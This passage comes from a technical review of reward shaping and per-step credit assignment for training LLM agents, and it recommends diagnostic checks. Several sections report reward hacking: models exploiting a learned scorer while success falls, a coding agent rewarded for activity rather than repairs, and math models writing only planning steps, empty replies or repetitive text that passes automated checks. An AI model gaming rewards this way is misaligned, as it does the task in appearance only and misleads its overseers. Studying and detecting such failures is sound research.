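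Normalising each turn separately matters because the returns rose steadily with the turn number. Suppose they range from −6 to −4 at turn 2 and from −2 to 0 at turn 12. Subtracting a single mean of −3 would discourage every early reply and encourage every late one, good or bad. Using separate means removes this error, but the method still compares replies from different conversations. A conversation that has already gone well has less room to improve, so a good late reply in it can look worse than average.

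On EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.7 before training and 58.2 after training with MICA. GRPO, which received the same rewards added up over each conversation, reached 28.2. A baseline that gave each reply its own immediate reward, without any return, reached 50.3. Most of the gain therefore came from feedback on every turn. Returns alone scored higher than immediate rewards alone on this model (54.5 vs. 50.8) but lower on an 8-billion-parameter model (36.1 vs. 38.5).

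MICA's returns add up a judge's scores rather than a task reward. EMPA uses the same scoring scheme as the training environment, which favours any method that optimises that scheme. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, MICA improved the four models it trained by at most about four points.

### A scorer trained on average returns

The closest relative of IRCR among these methods is AgentPRM, which Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, tested on ALFWorld. A process reward model is a network that scores each step. AgentPRM trains one to predict the average return that followed a state-action pair in the agent's own attempts:

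Q̂(s, a) = (1 / N(s, a)) × the sum of (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + …) over the N(s, a) attempts that took action a in state s

Choudhury rescales these averages to between 0 and 1, as IRCR does. The state contains the agent's whole history of observations and actions, so the agent attempts each task several times to make state-action pairs repeat.

The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores. It chooses between actions in a given state and never adds up scores along an episode, so the agent gains nothing by visiting high-scoring states more often. A penalty discourages the new policy from moving far from the one that produced the attempts, because the scores describe how that earlier policy tends to finish and become less accurate as the new policy departs from it.

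After each round of training, Choudhury collected new attempts and retrained the scorer. Over three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. Within each round, success rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting errors in the scorer. The further gains in later rounds support retraining the scorer, but the experiment had no control that trained for equally long with the first scorer.

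A scorer trained on 10,000 attempts also showed clear reward hacking. After about 400 training steps, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the average score on held-out data kept rising. The hacked signal was computed from task returns. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not reveal the hacking, because all their scores rose together. Choudhury leaves open how to detect the problem without measuring success.

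With the same amount of data, a second run began at 64% success and fell to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed in a fixed signal from a reference policy μ that succeeded 65% of the time:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q̂(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

A^μ is an action's advantage when the reference policy chooses every later action. At α = 0.5, success rose steadily to 82%, well above the reference policy's rate. The fixed signal came from 70,000 attempts by the reference policy, so training may have been steadier as much because of the extra data as because the signal stayed fixed.

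### Credit from expert labels and correct answers

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate phones, but it takes its step scores from recorded expert demonstrations. It has a model propose eight actions at every recorded screen and links them into eight attempts. Hand-set rules compare each action with the expert's. For example, a tap scores lower the farther it is from the expert's tap. An attempt ends at its first invalid action, even if that action might have worked on a real phone.

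The rewards for an attempt's steps must add up to a target:

target = average step score + T/N_ref + 1 if the attempt succeeded

T is the length of the attempt, and N_ref is the length of the expert's attempt. The program gives positive credit to the valid steps in proportion to their scores and penalises the invalid step. It then spreads the rest of the target equally over the valid steps.

Fixing the total can give good steps more reward in a failed attempt than in a flawless one. If the expert took ten steps, a flawless attempt has a target of 3, or 0.3 per step. Suppose another attempt takes four perfect steps and then fails completely on the fifth. Its target is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If we leave out an extra penalty for errors in long attempts, the failed step gets −1 and each step before it gets 0.575, almost twice as much as in the flawless attempt. The method also gives every step the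 attempt's whole target, 3 or 1.3, which favours the flawless attempt.

On Android tasks of at least 14 steps, the share of correct actions peaked at about 66% with SOLAR-RL, while GRPO levelled off at 58% to 60% after the same preparatory training. GRPO's average reward also collapsed after about 600 updates. These results support the use of detailed feedback on long tasks, but here the feedback was based on expert labels, not returns. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a learned judge could replace the labels, but warn that it could introduce noise and reward hacking.

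TRACE needs only the correct final answer. Before and after every search or other tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how likely it would be to write the correct answer, given everything found so far. If ℓₖ is the average log-probability per token of that answer after k calls, the remaining gap is dₖ = ε − ℓₖ, where ε is a small constant. The credit for the next call is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

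The agent earns log 2, or about 0.69, for halving the remaining gap, however large the gap is. It earns only 0.02 for narrowing the gap from 5.1 to 5.0.

A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, so TRACE averages δ over the current call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose a search leaves the gap unchanged, opening a document halves it, and the third call leaves it unchanged. The search then gets a credit of 0.23. The update multiplies this credit by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's advantage. Turns that reach the end of the attempt also receive some of the outcome.

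Before the averaging, the credits are differences of a potential, so calls that undo each other get no net credit. But the theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't apply to TRACE, because the final potential isn't 0 and the credits go directly into the update without a critic to add them up. An agent can earn full credit for finding the evidence and then answer wrongly, so most of the weight still has to go on the outcome.

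Unlike a method based on returns, TRACE can learn from a group in which every attempt fails, because it uses the correct answer to identify which failures came closer. The table shows the results on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 30 billion parameters | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

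Tao and colleagues also tried a later checkpoint, from training step 200, as the frozen model. This raised the smaller model's score only slightly, from 35.6 to 36.1. AgentPRM depends more on new data, probably because its scores predict how the current policy will finish, while TRACE's scores measure the evidence already in the transcript.

Too much weight on the turn credit reduced the score from 35.6 to 31.1, and looking too many calls ahead reduced it to 28.9, below GRPO's score. Each figure comes from one run. TRACE suits tasks with a short known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one particular solution would measure progress on a software repair that spans several files.

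### Rewards for looking busy

Only some of these signals come from task returns, so a failure of hand-set points is not evidence against averaged returns.

| Method | Source of the step signal | Does the source change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO and GiGPO | Task returns | Yes, with every group of attempts |
| AgentPRM | Task returns, through a trained network | Yes, with every round |
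| MICA | Returns made of a judge's scores | New attempts, same scoring scheme |
| SOLAR-RL | Expert labels and hand-set rules | New attempts, same labels and rules |
| TRACE | The correct answer and a frozen model | New attempts, same answer and model |

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the coding agent that edited files and ran tests without repairing bugs. The agent, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained with GRPO on about 280 real bugs and at first was rewarded only if the tests passed. Almost every attempt failed, so most groups of attempts had no differences in reward for GRPO to compare. Within about 30 training steps, the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens.

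Later versions added hand-designed points for the length of the output, the commands run and the changes made to files. These points gave attempts in the same group different scores, which restored a gradient. With further changes to the settings, the last run stayed stable for 146 steps. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model repaired essentially no more bugs than before.

Verma concludes that the model learned from the points to be active instead of making repairs. The recorded rewards only partly support this, because the average fell slightly, from 0.196 to 0.181, and a model getting better at collecting points should have scored higher. Verma also blames the size of the model, the small set of bugs and the single score per attempt, but no run separated these causes. The case still shows that a signal can break ties between attempts without helping the model learn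 the task. Averages of past returns would not have rewarded activity in failed attempts, but with so few passes, the model would have learned little from them either.

### Summed scores and the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traced another failure to the way training adds up step scores. The team trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct. They then used its scores as rewards in the usual way, crediting each step with the sum of the scores from that step on. The model collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 it averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

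The scorer gave high marks to steps that planned or restated the problem and low marks to solution attempts that contained errors, so the model learned to write only the planning. An answer with three planning steps worth 0.9 each, a wrong calculation worth −0.5 and a final step worth 0.2 would total 2.4. Three more planning steps would raise the total to 5.1. IRCR's guidance rewards come from task returns instead of human labels, but its critic adds them up in the same way, so it has the same weakness.

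Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the worst score still to come. If w is the worst step,

Gₜ = the minimum of rₜ, …, rₙ if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the example, the first four steps now get −0.5 and the last gets 0, however much planning the model adds. In practice, the method approximates this by weighting each score so that the lowest ones dominate. With this method, the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on verified answers alone. On one of the benchmarks, it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many steps.

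The choice of baseline could reintroduce a preference for solutions of a certain length. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other attempts' average step score from every step, solutions with more steps had more subtracted in total. The model learned to write its whole answer as one very long step. This is the same error as adding a constant to every reward when episodes differ in length.

Taking the minimum delayed exploitation but did not end it. From about step 270, the model began giving empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you". The scorer rated these highly because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, which did not show that no solution would follow. Rewarding correct final answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one of the five benchmarks, where the score rose from 60.0 to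 82.5, though two other models improved more evenly.

With the weight of the process scores doubled, a run that also used verified answers collapsed at step 365. The collapse began when long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer passed the automatic check and earned the full reward. Within five updates, the model had learned to repeat itself. Giving these solutions no reward barely helped, because the model learned forms of repetition that the program's test missed.

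## Checks to run before trusting a shaping reward

Most of the failures described so far show up in numbers that a designer can record with little effort, some before training begins. The table lists ten checks in the order to run them. Published experiments support only some of these checks. The others either follow from the formula for the guidance reward or are advice based on how the failures arise.

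| Check | Bad result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of returns | All returns are equal | Follows from the formula |
| Episode length | Longer episodes with the same return collect more shaped reward | Follows from the formula |
| Completeness of the state | An earlier choice changes which action is better | Reasoned advice |
| Coverage | Few trajectories pass through important regions | Experiments with a related method |
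| Task return beside shaped return | Only the shaped return rises | Experiments, with many false alarms |
| Length and repeated states | The agent takes longer or goes in circles | Published cases, no tested threshold |
| Ranking of held-out trajectories | The best trajectories rank too low | Small user studies with other rewards |
| Task score against baselines | A simpler method does as well | Proposed standard and published examples |
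| Shuffled returns | The gain survives the shuffling | Reasoned advice |
| Fading out the shaping | The task score collapses | Experiments with mixed results |

### Before training

One check is to run the policy that will collect the data and see whether its returns differ. If they are all equal, their averages can't show which states are better. If 300 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1% (95% confidence), so waiting for a success could take a very long time. It makes more sense to change the exploration method, add a demonstration or, as Vastola and Rajan's results suggest, start the agent closer to the goal.

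Points for partial progress also make returns differ, but the average return then no longer measures only task success. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed attempts that would all score 0 might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. These differences let training start, but an average of such scores favours attempts with many successful tool calls, whether or not those calls bring the agent closer to finishing. A designer who adds such points should record them separately from the task return.

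The next check is to compare the total discounted guidance reward of recorded episodes that have the same task return but different lengths. If the longer episodes have higher totals, the agent has a reason to stall. One fix is to keep giving the agent the episode's rescaled return after the episode ends.

Loops need a separate test, and Bahrpeyma recommends looking for profitable ones. If one round of k steps earns a discounted total of L, repeating it forever is worth

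L / (1 − γᵏ)

A loop is dangerous if the discounted shaping reward from repeating it exceeds the value of finishing the task. For example, Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a reward, written by a language model, that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. At γ = 0.99, even a tight circle with a turn after each step would earn a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99²) if the episode never ended, which is about the same as an immediate task reward of 1. Their agent did learn to walk in circles, and it solved the task in only about 5% of attempts.

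You can check whether the state is complete by splitting the trajectories through a state by an earlier choice and comparing the averages within each group. In the two-policy example, a₄ has a higher overall average than a₃, 1.8 to 1.2, but a₃ has the higher average both after a₁ (1 to 0) and after a₂ (3 to 2). When the overall ranking is reversed in both groups like this, the error comes from mixing policies, and data from a single policy would correct it.

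If the split shows that a₃ is better after a₁ but a₄ is better after a₂, the state has to record the first choice. When there are too many earlier choices to test, a designer can train two networks on episodes from a single policy to predict the reward still to come. One gets only the current state as input, and the other gets the full history of the episode so far. If the network with the full history is much more accurate on new episodes, the state is missing information that helps predict that reward.

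The last check is to count how many different trajectories pass through each region. Counting visits would be misleading, because one trajectory can stay in a region for a hundred steps. An action that has failed in all nine trials could still have a success rate of up to 28% (again with 95% confidence), so an average of 0 is a weak reason to avoid it. The best remedy is to collect more trajectories through regions that have few, but using a neutral default reward there takes less effort.

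*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) shows how much the recorded episodes can matter. It trains a network on them to assign a reward to each step, then tests those rewards in 13 combinations of task and algorithm. With episodes from random behaviour, the learned rewards beat the unshaped delayed reward in seven combinations, did about as well in four and worse in two. With noisy data that included a few near-expert episodes, they performed very well in ten. Averaging returns is a different method, but it also depends on what the recorded episodes contain.

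### During training

One check is to plot the task return and the shaped return on the same time axis. For IRCR, the plot should use guidance rewards in their original units, because a new record return shrinks all the rescaled rewards even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Both returns should come from separate test episodes without random exploration. In *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of simulated car parking, the average score levelled off at about 50 during training, but the same policy scored 95.6 over 1,000 test episodes without random actions.

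Wang, Tang and colleagues turned this comparison into automatic rules. After a 500-episode trial, their program warns of possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The circling agent would pass 0.5 after 25 steps forward. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, the program warns that the shaping may be too weak.

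These thresholds do not transfer well between tasks. When Wang, Tang and colleagues tested increasing values for the 0.5 limit, from 0.3 to 1.0, average success rose from 80% to 99% on DoorKey-8×8 but fell from 74% to 48% on KeyCorridor. Each figure comes from at most five runs, which varied widely.

The rule failed on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, where the program had no definition of success and always recorded a success rate of 0. Since the rewards were in the hundreds or thousands, every trial triggered the warning, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that warns when the average return in the second half of a trial is below 90% of the average in the first half. The new rule stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results.

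A warning is a reason to watch some episodes before deciding whether to change the reward. The run can continue if the agent is getting closer to the goal, but the reward needs correcting if the agent is only collecting bonuses.

Guidance rewards can also be compared with the current policy's returns. Each guidance reward is an average of past returns, so its average along the policy's path, in the original return units, should be close to what the policy earns. In the example where halves of two solutions do not fit together, the preferred actions both had a guidance reward of 0.8, but together they always failed. A gap like this suggests that the state is missing information or that old, lucky episodes have too much weight.

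The designer should plot episode length separately for successes and failures. Suppose failures always last 30 steps. During training, the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, while successful attempts lengthen from 10 steps to 15. The overall average falls from 26 steps to 18, even though the agent now takes 50% longer to succeed. The designer should also record how often the agent returns to a state it has already visited in the same episode. Some tasks require backtracking, so a rise in revisits matters most when the task return stays flat.

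### Why a good overall ranking is not enough

A shaping reward should give better trajectories higher totals. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing every pair of trajectories. If the shaped totals put C pairs in the right order and D pairs in the wrong order, and there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the order is reversed. The table applies this to the two-policy example by summing the original guidance rewards over each possible trajectory.

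| Actions | True return | Shaped total | True rank | Shaped rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂, a₃ | 3 | 3.3 | 1 | 2 |
| a₂, a₄ | 2 | 3.9 | 2 | 1 |
| a₁, a₃ | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 4 |
| a₁, a₄ | 0 | 2.7 | 4 | 3 |

Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Comparing the 20 recorded episodes instead of the four distinct trajectories makes the reward look better, with about 85% of comparisons between different trajectories correct and a τ of 0.69. This is because the data contain many copies of the two common trajectories, which the reward ranks correctly. The reward still ranks the best trajectory second, and an agent that maximises the shaped total loses a point.

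A harmless reward and a harmful one can also have the same τ. If a reward ranks four trajectories correctly except for swapping the two worst or the two best, τ is 0.67 in either case. An agent that maximises the reward still finds the best trajectory when the two worst are swapped, but chooses the second-best when the two best are swapped. The designer should therefore check the top of the ranking separately and note how much true return the agent would lose by following the shaped totals.

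*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policy-gradient training, which directly makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. In its simplified model, reward errors usually do little harm if they affect outputs that the policy almost never produces or that score below the policy's initial average. Giving a mediocre but common output too low a reward can even speed up learning, because the policy is less likely to get stuck on it. In tests on language models, measures of ranking accuracy that accounted for how much different errors matter usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

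The test trajectories must be separate from those used to compute the guidance rewards. Otherwise, if no two trajectories share a state-action pair, every guidance reward is the return of its own trajectory, and for episodes of equal length τ is 1 even if every difference in return was luck. Some of the test trajectories should come from the newest policy, since it may have moved into regions that the older data barely cover.

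If the top of the ranking is wrong, the designer should do several runs of the trajectories with the highest shaped totals and those with the closest totals, then recompute the averages. If the order stays wrong, more data of the same kind probably won't help, and they should go back to splitting trajectories by earlier choices.

The published evidence for ranking checks comes from rewards that people design. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward with an expert's preferences using a version of Kendall's tau that handles ties. The paper proves that potential-based shaping leaves this score unchanged in tasks that never end, provided the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. The 11 practitioners in its user study chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often with access to the score.

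In a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained with these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the score and in 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups had only six and five members. Neither study tested averages of past returns.

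### After training

Whether to accept the policy should depend only on the task reward. Bahrpeyma proposes a reporting standard that includes several training runs, an unshaped baseline and the same amount of tuning for every method. The review includes no check of how many published studies follow this recommendation.

Each run should collect its own trajectories and build its own reward. When Wang, Tang and colleagues trained ten agents on DoorKey-8×8 with the same generated reward, success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. With ten different generated rewards and the same training seed, the standard deviation was 47.5 points, so repeated runs with one reward would have hidden almost all of the variation.

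The number of runs also limits which differences we can detect. If success rates have a standard deviation of 40 points across runs, the difference between two groups of ten runs has a standard error of about 18 points, so a difference of 20 points could easily be chance. Testing each agent for more episodes doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same agents more precisely.

Agents trained without shaping sometimes do better. On LavaGap, a small grid with a dangerous strip of lava, they succeeded in 64% of attempts, compared with 54% for agents trained on the revised rewards of Wang, Tang and colleagues. For a fair comparison, the unshaped baseline also needs the episodes that the other method used to build its reward. On Hopper, 600 extra episodes raised the unshaped return from 453 to 882, while agents trained on the revised rewards reached only 525 with the same total number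 of episodes. But on DoorKey-8×8, unshaped agents reached only 4.7% with extra training, compared with 97.6% for those trained on the revised rewards.

Unequal tuning can also reverse a comparison. An agent with an exploration bonus solved the smaller DoorKey-5×5 in 15% of attempts when the bonus had a weight of 0.1, but in all attempts when the weight was 0.01.

The advice to compare the guidance reward with an n-step baseline, which keeps the task reward, rests on reasoning. If the baseline does as well, there is little reason to accept the risks of a substitute objective. If the guidance reward changes during training, Bahrpeyma also recommends comparing it with a frozen version and with the best available fixed potential.

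Another control is to shuffle the returns among the trajectories and train a new agent on the resulting averages. These rewards no longer carry information about which behaviour worked, so if the agent still improves, the gain must come from something else, such as Hopper's incentive to stay upright.

A designer who claims that a method tolerates bad guidance should test it with deliberately wrong guidance. Behboudian and colleagues point out that the original tests of dynamic potential-based advice did not include such guidance, and so did not reveal the flaw in its guarantee.

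### Fading out the shaping

If the policy passes these tests, the designer can gradually remove the shaping and continue training on the task reward alone. When the shaping is an added term, this means lowering its weight to 0. Too high a weight can also do harm while the shaping is still in use. In *SLOPE* (2026), which adds potential-based rewards, performance was best at a weight of 1 and fell at higher weights because the shaping overshadowed the task reward.

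Abruptly replacing IRCR's reward with the task reward can cause problems because Q-values under IRCR can be near 100, while they cannot exceed 1 in a task that gives 1 point for success. It therefore makes sense to keep the policy fixed until a critic has learned the task values. This advice is also based on reasoning.

If the task score holds or rises, the agent no longer needs the shaping. If it falls and stays low, the designer should return to the last good policy and fade the shaping more slowly. The agent may still need the extra reward to find success, as in Forbes and colleagues' experiment. A fall does not show that the shaped policy was bad, since that policy may have had the highest task score of the run.

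How quickly to lower the shaping reward's weight depends on the quality of its guidance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and phase out good advice too soon. Lowering the weight only while the task score doesn't fall would avoid setting a schedule in advance, but it requires regular test episodes.

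### Action guidance

Instead of changing one agent's reward, a designer can train two agents. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, train a main agent only on the sparse task reward and an auxiliary agent on a shaped reward. At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions. After a set period, its share falls steadily, usually to 0. Both agents learn from all the episodes, each with its own reward. Since the main agent often learns from actions that the auxiliary agent chose, the program weights its updates by

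ρ = π_main(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π_b is the policy that chose the action. The program also limits how much this ratio can change the policy in one update.

The tests used a simple real-time strategy game, with hand-designed shaping rewards and ten runs per setting. In the "long" version, the auxiliary agent led for 2 million steps, and its share then fell to 0 over another 7 million. In the "short" version, these periods were 0.8 million and 1 million steps. The table gives average task rewards and the spread between runs.

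| Training | Attack | Build combat units | Defeat an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Action guidance, long | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Action guidance, short | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |

The short version failed on the hardest task, defeating an enemy, and was unreliable at building units. Skipping updates from batches with no task reward raised its score for building units to 9.48 but did not help it defeat the enemy. With the long version, the same change raised the score against the enemy from 0.11 to 0.52 but lowered the score for building units from 8.31 to 6.96. Huang and Ontañón call these results inconclusive.

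The main agent can also copy the auxiliary agent's habits. In the unit-building task, agents trained on the shaped reward first gathered all the resources, then built combat units. With the short version and skipped updates, the main agent learned to do both at once, but with the long version it copied the slower order. More guidance helped the main agent find success but left it less room to improve on the auxiliary agent's behavior.

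The design would suit IRCR because an off-policy learner could train both agents from one replay buffer, provided the buffer stores the task reward as well as the episode's return. Huang and Ontañón did not test rewards built from past returns. If the auxiliary agent never reaches a success, the main agent still has no task reward to learn from.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, also train two policies on shared data, but let the main one use both rewards. If J is a policy's task return and H its return under the shaping reward, the main policy π maximises

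J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H learns from the shaping reward alone. Whenever π earns less task return than π_H, the program increases the weight of the task reward. In tests on simulated robots, this outperformed standard training on the shaping reward, and it also worked well with rewards designed by non-experts. But if the shaping reward is so misleading that π_H never succeeds, π can satisfy the constraint without succeeding either, so the designer still needs an unshaped baseline.
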